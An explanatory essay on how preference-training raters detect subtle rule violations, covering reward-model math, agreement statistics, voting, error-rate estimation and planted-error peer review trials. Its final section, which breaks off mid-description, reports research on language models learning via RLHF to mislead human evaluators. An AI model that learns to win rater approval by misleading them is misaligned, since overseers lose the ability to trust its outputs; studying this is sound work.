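# Experts and Crowdworkers as Raters of Rule-Following: Who Detects Subtle Violations

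## What raters are asked to do, and how their reliability is measured

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. Almost anyone can do this for everyday requests. Some answers, though, must follow a specialised convention, which is a rule that belongs to a profession or community and that people must learn to apply. Examples include Wikipedia's policy of neutral wording and the standards for accurate translation and safe clinical advice. A subtle violation is a breach of such a rule that an untrained reader misses because the answer is still fluent and plausible. Whether a model learns to avoid subtle violations depends on whether its raters can detect them.

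The two broad groups of raters are crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks through online platforms and need no training in the subject, and experts, who have training or practice in the standard they apply.

### How preference training works

Preference training means training a model on judgments of which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired raters first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same request, and the team broke each ranking into pairs (nine outputs give 36). They used these pairs to train a reward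 model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, the language model answered new requests and was trained to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. Humans labelled nothing in this stage, so the raters' rankings affected the finished model only through the reward model.

The score has an exact meaning. Most work of this kind assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

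P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scored answer about 73%, and a lead of two points gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries of Reddit posts, predicted the log odds that a summary was the better one "as judged by our labelers". The formula has no term for truth or for following a rule. If raters regularly pick the smoother answer and overlook the breach in it, the smoother answer gets the higher score. Since only differences in score count, a pair in which both answers break the same rule in the same way teaches the model nothing about that rule. Such pairs are not unusual. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from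 Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on offer, and every answer on offer may be wrong.

A variant does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the language model can supply the score itself. An answer's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability when training began. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The method, known as DPO, is now a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). DPO changes little about the raters' task. It fits the same kind of formula to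 the same choices as RLHF does, so a violation that raters overlook affects training under either method.

### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, reports that 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's education. The screening test they passed mainly compared their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content with the researchers' own, rather than testing knowledge of medicine or law. According to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers used crowdworkers the same year and did not filter them by agreement, hoping that the variety of the data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter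 checking.

Since then, some of the work has moved to people with credentials. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor were placing doctors and engineers in similar jobs. Companies still use general raters too. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors. ConductAtlas quotes a later safety document, the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, which describes workers from data platforms who do preference selection and safety evaluation. The proportions of expert and general raters are hard to know because companies publish little about how they collect preference data.

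A credential does not make someone an expert rater for every task. A tax lawyer judging whether a Wikipedia article is neutral has no more training in Wikipedia's neutrality policy than a crowdworker has, unless the lawyer also edits Wikipedia.

### What question is the rater answering?

A click on the better answer can be a reply to quite different questions.

- **Does it read well?** A rater needs only a good command of the language.
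- **Does it convince me?** Here the rater's own knowledge comes in, and so does the rater's trust. A confident false answer can pass.
- **Does it break rule R?** The rater has to know R and recognise a breach of it in an unfamiliar sentence, whatever the rater happens to like.

Raters asked to pick the better answer can weigh different qualities however they like. Lambert lists known biases in preference data towards long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery. This is roughly what one would expect if raters base many of their choices on style and persuasiveness.

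Developers can also ask the questions separately. Ouyang and colleagues had raters give each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no flags for particular faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, used separate tasks. In one, raters chose the response they preferred. In another, they received a single rule, for example that Sparrow must not make assumptions about the user, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and reported whether they had succeeded.

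The question raters are asked also determines who is qualified to answer it. Coyne argues that raters who provide evidence about a factual matter need credentials, either first-hand knowledge or expertise, while raters who provide evidence about a community's tastes can qualify by being a representative sample of it. On that view, a crowdworker is a good judge of whether ordinary readers enjoy a text but may be a poor judge of whether it follows a professional rule. Coyne also criticizes instructions such as OpenAI's, which told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters cannot tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words, or the community's. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains part of the low agreement among raters.

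An invented pair of sentences shows how a rule can separate from good style:

> The senator said that the bill would close rural clinics.
>
> The senator pointed out that the bill would close rural clinics.

Both sentences are grammatical and clear, and a reader asked which flows better might well choose the second. But "pointed out" presents the senator's claim as a fact, which is why Wikipedia's style guidance tells editors to prefer "said". An experienced editor would flag the second sentence if the effect of the bill were in dispute, while someone who didn't know the convention would have no reason to notice a problem.

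### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a rater detects violations. The hit rate is the share of real violations that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant items that the rater flags. Both are needed, since a rater who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Suppose 100 texts contain 10 violations. A lenient rater flags 2 of the violations and wrongly flags 1 of the 90 compliant texts. A careful rater flags 9 violations and wrongly flags 12 compliant texts.

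| Rater | Violations flagged (of 10) | Compliant texts flagged (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 1 | 20% | 1% | 91% |
| Careful | 9 | 12 | 90% | 13% | 87% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all 100 verdicts that are right. The lenient rater scores highest on this measure, and someone who approves every text without reading it beats the careful rater. Compliant texts outnumber violations nine to one, so accuracy mostly depends on how a rater judges compliant texts. If there were 50 violations and 50 compliant texts, and both raters kept the same rates, the lenient rater would score about 59% and the careful rater about 88%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how common the violations were.

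Of the careful rater's 21 flags, 12 are mistaken, and unless somebody checks them, the developer will train the model away from harmless wording. How many false alarms are worth one more hit depends on the standard, since missing a drug interaction is more serious than missing a "pointed out". Changing a rater's strictness does not improve their ability to tell texts that break the rule from texts that follow it. A rater who flags 30% of texts at random will have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of about 30% each, and becoming stricter raises both together.

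### Measures of agreement

Computing a hit rate requires knowing which texts contain violations. Often nobody knows, so researchers instead report inter-rater agreement, which is how consistently raters give the same answers about the same items. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the available measures. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It overstates reliability when one label dominates, because two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree.

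Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportions of yes and no:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 texts, and 5 of the flagged texts are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 0.90. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the agreement expected by chance by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products, which here gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, or (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The guide gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement, though James warns that no set of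 thresholds is generally accepted.

When a label is rare, kappa can be low even though raters agree on almost every text. If one rater flags nothing and the other flags 4 texts in 100, they agree on 96%, but chance agreement is also 96%, so kappa is zero. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline, and kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one of them gave the dominant answer every time, despite high raw agreement. Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by rare labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators said yes to one criterion in only 11.8% of cases, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models used as raters, reports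 raw agreement beside the corrected figures because lopsided labels are common in safety ratings. For subtle violations, a low kappa is more than an artefact of rare labels, because agreement on 96 texts that both raters pass is no evidence that they can find the same four bad ones.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings and can count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. For two raters with complete yes-or-no data, alpha is close but not identical to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools both raters' labels to estimate chance disagreement. James treats the two as identical in this case.

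The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Researchers compute it either for a single rater or for the average of a panel, and the choice matters a great deal because averaging cancels individual noise. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade, below the level Krippendorff regards as reliable, and an ICC of 0.802 for panel averages, which counts as good. When the same annotators chose between two answers, their picks matched in 72.1% of cases, for a kappa of 0.421.

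Preference judgments in general show middling agreement. Ouyang and colleagues' screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time, and a second group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters relabeled part of an older preference dataset. They reached an alpha of 0.25 among themselves and matched the original choices 59% of the time.

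### Why agreement is not accuracy

If a second rater flagged the same three texts as the lenient rater in the table and approved the other 97, their percentage agreement would be 100% and their kappa would be 1. Each would still have missed eight of the ten violations. No agreement statistic can reveal this, because none of the formulas includes the right answers. James distinguishes reliability, the consistency with which raters apply a scheme, from validity, whether they are measuring the intended thing. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. James also cites work suggesting that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgments, which may then coincide and raise agreement. Experts can have the same problem, because people with the same training can miss the same violations.

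Adding raters does not help when most of them miss the violation. If three raters each independently catch 20% of violations, a majority vote catches about 10%, even though the panel's verdicts look more consistent than any one rater's.

Comparing raters' labels with those of people who know the standard measures the raters' accuracy, provided the reference labels are right. Coyne distinguishes these "gold" labels from checks based on agreement, and notes that OpenAI used them when it compared candidate raters with its own researchers. That comparison measured how closely candidates matched the researchers' judgment, so it could only be as good as the researchers' understanding of the rule.

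*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study of preference training, found that hired raters often disagreed with the researchers who hired them. When asked to pick the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of items, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired raters on 38% of items for sentiment and 46% for summaries. The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who had trained it, because a good result would show that the model had learned to please those raters but not whether the raters had been judging the right thing.

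## How the choice of raters sets the target of training

A reward model reproduces the split of opinion among its raters, so changing the raters can change which answer scores higher. For example, suppose that of two answers to the same request, A is fluent but subtly breaks a rule, while B is plainer but follows it. Let p be the share of judgments that favour B.

### The reward gap in a mixed pool

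Training searches for the gap in scores, Δ = r(B) − r(A), that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The Bradley–Terry formula gives B a winning chance of s = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where exp(x) means 2.718… to the power x. The average penalty per judgment is

L = −p ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

and its slope with respect to Δ is s − p. The penalty is lowest where this slope is zero, which happens when the predicted share s equals the actual share p. Solving for Δ gives

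r(B) − r(A) = ln(p / (1 − p))

B gets the higher score if more than half of the judgments favour it.

Let e be the share of raters who see the violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these raters pick B with probability 0.9 and that the others, who judge mostly by style, pick B with probability 0.3. Then p = 0.9e + 0.3(1 − e).

| Raters who see the violation (e) | Judgments favouring B (p) | Reward gap, r(B) − r(A) |
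|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| 10% | 0.36 | −0.58 |
| 33.3% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| 100% | 0.90 | +2.20 |

When one rater in ten is informed, training rewards the violation. The break-even point is one informed rater in three. It is below one half because the informed raters nearly all agree, while the others are more divided.

The break-even share depends on how attractive the violating answer is to raters who miss the violation. If they pick B 45% of the time, 11% of all raters need to notice the violation for B to break even, but if they pick B only 10% of the time, half do. If the uninformed raters flipped coins, p would be 0.5 + 0.4e, and B would be preferred overall with any share of informed raters. Random guesses therefore only weaken the signal. The reward can favor the violating answer when the violation also makes that answer more appealing, as a confident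 diagnosis might appeal more than a properly cautious one.

Later training can turn a modest gap into a large change in behaviour. If the constant in DPO's reward formula is 0.1, a common setting, fully fitting a gap of −0.58 cuts the odds of B relative to A by a factor of about 315.

The formula is exact only if the model can set the gap for this kind of pair independently of everything else it has learned. A real network uses the same parameters for all pairs, so a penalty learned from blatant violations may carry over to subtle ones, and so may a learned preference for fluency. Developers also rarely know e. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that the methods sections of most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics, let alone hit rates.

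### More raters from the same pool

Showing each pair to several raters and keeping the majority verdict makes matters worse when p = 0.36. B wins 36% of the time with one rater, about 30% with three, 17% with eleven and under 1% with 101. Training on the verdicts of three-person panels moves the reward gap from −0.58 to about −0.87. Keeping every vote as a separate training example avoids this shift, but extra votes then only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong gap.

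Majority voting amplifies whichever side the pool of raters already favors. If 40% of raters saw the violation, p would be 0.54 and voting would help, with B winning 56% of the time with three raters and about 79% with 101.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. He assumed that voters are independent and that each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches certainty. If it is below one half, larger groups do worse, and a single person does best.

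The theorem needs a correct answer that exists apart from the vote. Its other conditions are harder to meet. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that voters who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence, language, concepts and habits of thought. Crowdworkers who rate alone at home don't influence one another, but they may all still take "pointed out" as a harmless synonym for "said".

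Competence also varies from case to case. A rater who is right about most pairs can still be usually wrong about a misleading minority, and subtle violations are misleading almost by definition. The encyclopedia entry gives a version of the theorem that allows for this. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side. Suppose that raters tend towards the right answer on 85% of pairs and towards the wrong one on 15%. A huge panel will then be right 85% of the time, and almost all of its errors will fall on the other 15%.

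Adding weaker raters to a strong one can also reduce accuracy. If an expert who picks the correct answer, B, 90% of the time joins a panel with two people who each pick it 30% of the time, the majority is right only 47% of the time. A panel of three such experts would be right 97% of the time if their errors were independent.

### Extension, evidence and authority

All of this assumes that a rater who prefers A has made a mistake. Whether that is so depends on why the developer consulted raters, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. Under *evidence*, they supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have some right to settle how the system behaves because they represent the public, like a small legislature.

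Each role has consequences for how to run the work:

| Role of the raters | Whom to select | How to check them | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' labels, or against each other | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Against each other | A majority verdict can be defended |
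| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither designers' labels nor agreement is suitable | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither designers' labels nor agreement is suitable | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly used raters as an extension of its researchers' own judgment. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences" and chose raters partly for agreement with themselves. To Coyne, DeepMind seems to be asking raters for evidence when it asks whether Sparrow broke a particular rule. As an example of raters having authority, Coyne cites jury learning, a method in which a developer explicitly decides which groups of people, in what proportions, should determine a classifier's verdict.

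The meaning of p = 0.36 depends on the raters' role. Under extension, the raters have failed to copy the designers, and better instructions might fix that. If the raters serve as evidence about a fact, most of them are wrong. Under authority, there may be no error, because a properly chosen public has decided that it prefers the fluent answer.

Coyne's defence of majority verdicts on factual questions relies on Condorcet's reasoning, so it holds only where each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Checking raters against each other also does not reveal a blind spot they share.

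Coyne also argues that some combinations of roles are self-defeating. A developer cannot claim that raters speak for the public while removing those who disagree with the company. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the designers' opinion and the facts are different targets. They are compatible when the designers simply want the model to follow an outside standard. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to respect clinical guidelines should, on Coyne's account, choose raters for their ability to apply the guidelines rather than for their agreement with its staff.

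Wikipedia's neutrality policy is a less obvious case. Whether "pointed out" breaches it depends on how Wikipedia's editors apply the rule they made, not on a fact of nature. The question therefore belongs in Coyne's category of evidence about a community's views. Because that community is Wikipedia's editors, even a perfectly representative sample of the general public would be drawn from the wrong population.

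### The best case for experts and for the public

The case for experts is strongest where the standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. Neither the designers nor a cross-section of the public has any special insight into that, and a wrong dose is unsafe even if 64% of readers liked the explanation. For such questions, Coyne would even allow developers to exclude raters who lack the relevant knowledge. The arithmetic above supports this, since a few votes from people who usually see the violation are more reliable than a hundred from people who usually miss it.

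A representative public has a better claim where no such standard exists. Coyne would have raters with authority decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a politically charged issue, and a medical degree gives nobody a larger say in that decision. For questions of offensiveness, the developer is trying to measure the community's views, so ratings from a panel of specialists would measure something else.

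Two further arguments for using the public as raters apply even when the question has a factual answer. The first is that people in a particular situation may notice harms that well-trained outsiders overlook, so a varied pool of raters can detect a larger share of harms than a uniform one. The second is that somebody has to decide who counts as competent. *Jury Theorems* describes the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that even if some people judge better, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest. The objection has less force for rating than for government, because a developer can test whether a rater finds known violations, at least where experts apply the same standard. Being excluded is also less serious for a crowdworker who fails a test on drug interactions and loses a task than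 for a citizen who loses a vote.

Coyne recommends asking different groups of raters about different things. Pharmacists, for example, could check the dose while a broader group judges whether the explanation is clear. This division works well for a specialised convention because it separates two questions that a single click would combine. The public may be entitled to a say in whether a chatbot should follow Wikipedia's idea of neutrality, but people who know the policy should judge whether a given sentence breaks it. Coyne acknowledges that the division does not settle how much weight each judgment should get when the clearest answer has the wrong dose.

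### Raters who know different things

Expertise also varies within one person, from question to question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, built this into the preference formula by multiplying the difference in reward by a number β:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(B) − r(A))))

A rater with a β of zero guesses, while one with a large β nearly always picks the better option. Ordinary methods use the same β for every rater. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on both the rater and the pair, so a rater can be accurate in one area and unreliable in another. The expertise problem is then to decide which rater to ask about each pair without observing any rater's β.

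They tested how much this matters with four simulated teachers, each expert in a different region of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. When the training algorithm sent each question to a random teacher, the average final reward was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β, the rewards rose to 756 and 890. The walking result is more reliable, because the balancing scores varied widely over only five runs. Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's speciality. Choosing fewer of these, while still favouring pairs on which the reward model was unsure, gave average rewards of 794 and 939.

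The experimenters told the algorithm who the experts were, an advantage no developer has. The simulation also never set β below zero, so teachers who lacked expertise answered at random. As the coin-flipping case showed, random answers dilute the reward but don't reverse it. A crowdworker who prefers a violation because it is fluent behaves like a teacher with a negative β, which is a harder problem than the one in the simulation.

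Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or knowledge. They proved that when a developer trains the model on randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that measures an answer's average chance of being preferred to the other answers. With only two answers, this chance is p.

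Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of convenience from the information and 20% gain 50 points. The average user gains 9.2 points, but only 20% of judgments favour including the information, so its inclusion lowers the learned reward by 1.39. Similarly, a pharmacist's recognition of a fatal dose counts no more than a reader's slight preference for the other answer's tone.

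No better algorithm can fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons do not always contain enough information to rank answers by their average value to people. They also proved that the learned ranking does match the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition fails for subtle violations, since knowing the rule changes a rater's opinion only of the answers that break it. Another known flaw of Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, an editor determined to eliminate a violation could rank the offending answer below answers the editor considers worse.

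Their partial remedy is to have the reward model produce a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tried it on Anthropic's dataset of chatbot conversations, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. One version of the new model, which compared answers by the low end of their ranges, did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range signals that raters disagreed for reasons absent from the model's input. It does not show which raters were right, and if nearly all of them miss a violation, there is little disagreement to detect.

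### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers can try to identify the better raters from the ratings alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patients' records when the true answers are unknown. Much later work on crowdsourcing builds on their method. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, adapted it to train medical-image classifiers on the labels of several radiologists. They wanted an alternative to majority voting because several novices who make the same mistake will outvote a single expert.

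For raters who flag texts as violations, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with a guess. The probability that a text is a violation is the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each text, so that raters with better records count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

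This procedure often beats a simple vote, but it can fail badly when most raters miss the same kind of violation. Suppose that 100 texts contain 10 blatant violations, 10 subtle ones and 80 compliant texts. One expert flags all 20 violations, and four crowdworkers flag only the blatant ones. The estimated probability that each subtle case is a violation starts at 20% and falls to about 0.1% after one round. The procedure eventually estimates that the crowdworkers are perfect and that the expert has a false-alarm rate of 11%, even though only the expert labeled every text correctly.

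A better starting guess would not solve the problem. The method's key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, four people would hardly ever miss exactly the same ten texts, so one expert raising ten false alarms is a far more probable explanation, even though it is false. Raykar and colleagues concede that the assumption is not true in general, and give the example of advanced cancer, which almost every radiologist spots.

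The outcome changes if a second expert replaces one of the four crowdworkers. The method must then also account for the two experts' identical flags, and the probability it assigns to each subtle violation rises from 40% towards 100%, although a majority vote would still miss all ten. If a fourth crowdworker is added to that panel, the method fails again. An informed minority can therefore prevail, but only if it is large enough and its members rate the same texts.

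Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, studied the same weakness in medical testing, with diagnostic tests in place of raters. They simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, across 504 combinations of settings, and analysed the results as though all errors were independent. The analysis typically overstated the hit rates of the two correlated tests, with a median error of about 9 percentage points. It also underestimated how common the disease was and overstated the false alarm rates of the other two tests. The usual diagnostic plots identified the correlated pair in 12.1% of cases and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 64.9%.

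Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) have since applied this approach to language models in *RE-PO*. They estimate how likely each preference label is to be correct while they train the model, and reduce or even reverse the influence of labels that look wrong. Their method raised win rates on a general chat benchmark by up to 7 percentage points. It works with one rater per pair because it checks each label against the model's own prediction. But the model learns to predict from the raters' labels, so where most raters miss a violation, the method can treat an expert's correct label as an error. Cao and colleagues assume that each pair has a single true preference, and they prove that the method recovers raters' reliability only if the model's predictions already match the true preferences.

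*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, designed for robot control, that allows for raters who are systematically wrong. It gives each rater a trust score, and a negative score reverses how that rater's choices are interpreted. The method learned the right ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated raters and one who consistently tended to choose wrongly, but it learned the reverse ranking every time with one reliable rater and three bad ones. No method can do better from the choices alone, because reversing every reward and every trust score together leaves the predicted choices unchanged. There is therefore no way to tell from the data whether the majority is good or bad.

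Negative trust is also a poor fit for crowdworkers who miss subtle violations, because they are right about most other things. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who was wrong only some of the time, the method mostly ignored that rater's choices instead of reversing them. A single trust score per person cannot represent someone who is reliable on spelling but unreliable on neutrality. To find out which rules a rater is unreliable on, a developer needs some texts whose violations are already known.

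## Experiments with known errors: how many do readers catch?

Medical journals were testing their reviewers with papers that had errors added on purpose long before anyone trained chatbots on ratings. Peer reviewers count as expert raters because they are researchers who judge manuscripts for a journal before publication. In these tests, the standard they applied was whether a clinical study's design and analysis supported its conclusions.

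### Planted flaws in journal papers

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Smith, who then ran the *BMJ*, gives the results in an editorial, *Peer review* (1997). Of the 221 who replied, the median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. If every reviewer had an independent one-in-four chance of spotting each error, only about 10% would have found none, so some reviewers were probably much weaker than others. The trial was designed to test whether hiding the authors' names, or making reviewers sign their reports, would improve detection. Godlee found no significant difference between the groups, including one whose reviewers did not know they were in a study.

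A larger trial at the same journal tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited 609 reviewers and sent them, one at a time, three published reports of randomised trials. They had removed the authors' names and added nine major and five minor errors to each report. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), found that reviewers caught an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or about 30%. Reviewers did worse on the minor errors, finding between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five on average, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing. The reviewers were not rushing, since they spent an average of nearly two hours on each paper, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions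 to improve the quality of peer review*.

Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. They may have caught the randomisation error more often because randomisation is among the first things that students of clinical trials learn to check.

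Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76% recommended rejection. Noticing any one of the errors could give a reviewer a reason to reject the paper. A reviewer with a 25% chance of noticing each error has about a 92% chance of noticing at least one of nine, but only a 25% chance if the paper has just one. An AI answer with one subtle violation is closer to a paper with a single error.

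The training was either a full-day workshop or a self-study package. Two to three months later, reviewers who had used the package found 3.14 major errors in the second paper, and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96. On the third paper, about six months after that, the trained groups still found slightly more errors (3.37 and 3.18, against 2.71 without training), but the difference was no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which reviews the evidence up to April 2022, reports a small benefit with low certainty. Its figures, 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, come from a single trial whose numbers match those for the third paper.

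Trained reviewers also became harsher, with 92% of the self-study group recommending rejection of the second paper. Because every test paper deserved rejection, the trial could not measure the false-alarm rate on sound papers. It therefore cannot show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or only made them stricter.

Several features of the trial might have lowered or raised the scores. Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject a paper. Others discovered that the papers came from published articles, and either assumed the work must be good or guessed that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat better group.

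A positive result can also lead experts to catch fewer errors, even though the result is not part of the standard they are applying. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the identical methods higher in the positive version.

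### Training a model against raters who miss errors

Unlike a planted flaw, a language model's errors change during training, because training favours whatever its raters approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects the raters' ability to detect errors. Their models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They chose two tasks whose correct answers they could establish without the raters.

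In the question-answering task, the model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

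For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. After ten practice items, they kept 35 and dropped those who did badly, particularly anyone who agreed with the model blindly. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. These raters were more skilled and more heavily screened than ordinary crowdworkers, but they had no special knowledge of the passages or problems. They were paid more for accurate verdicts.

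Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take an ordinary reader around a quarter of an hour, so although raters could consult the passage, they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Those judging programs could run them on their own test cases.

The experiment used three training rewards:

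- **Task-specific:** a reward model that imitated human verdicts on arguments about similar passages. The people who gave those verdicts had no time limit.
- **General:** a reward model trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own requests.
- **Simple tests:** for programming, a reward for passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

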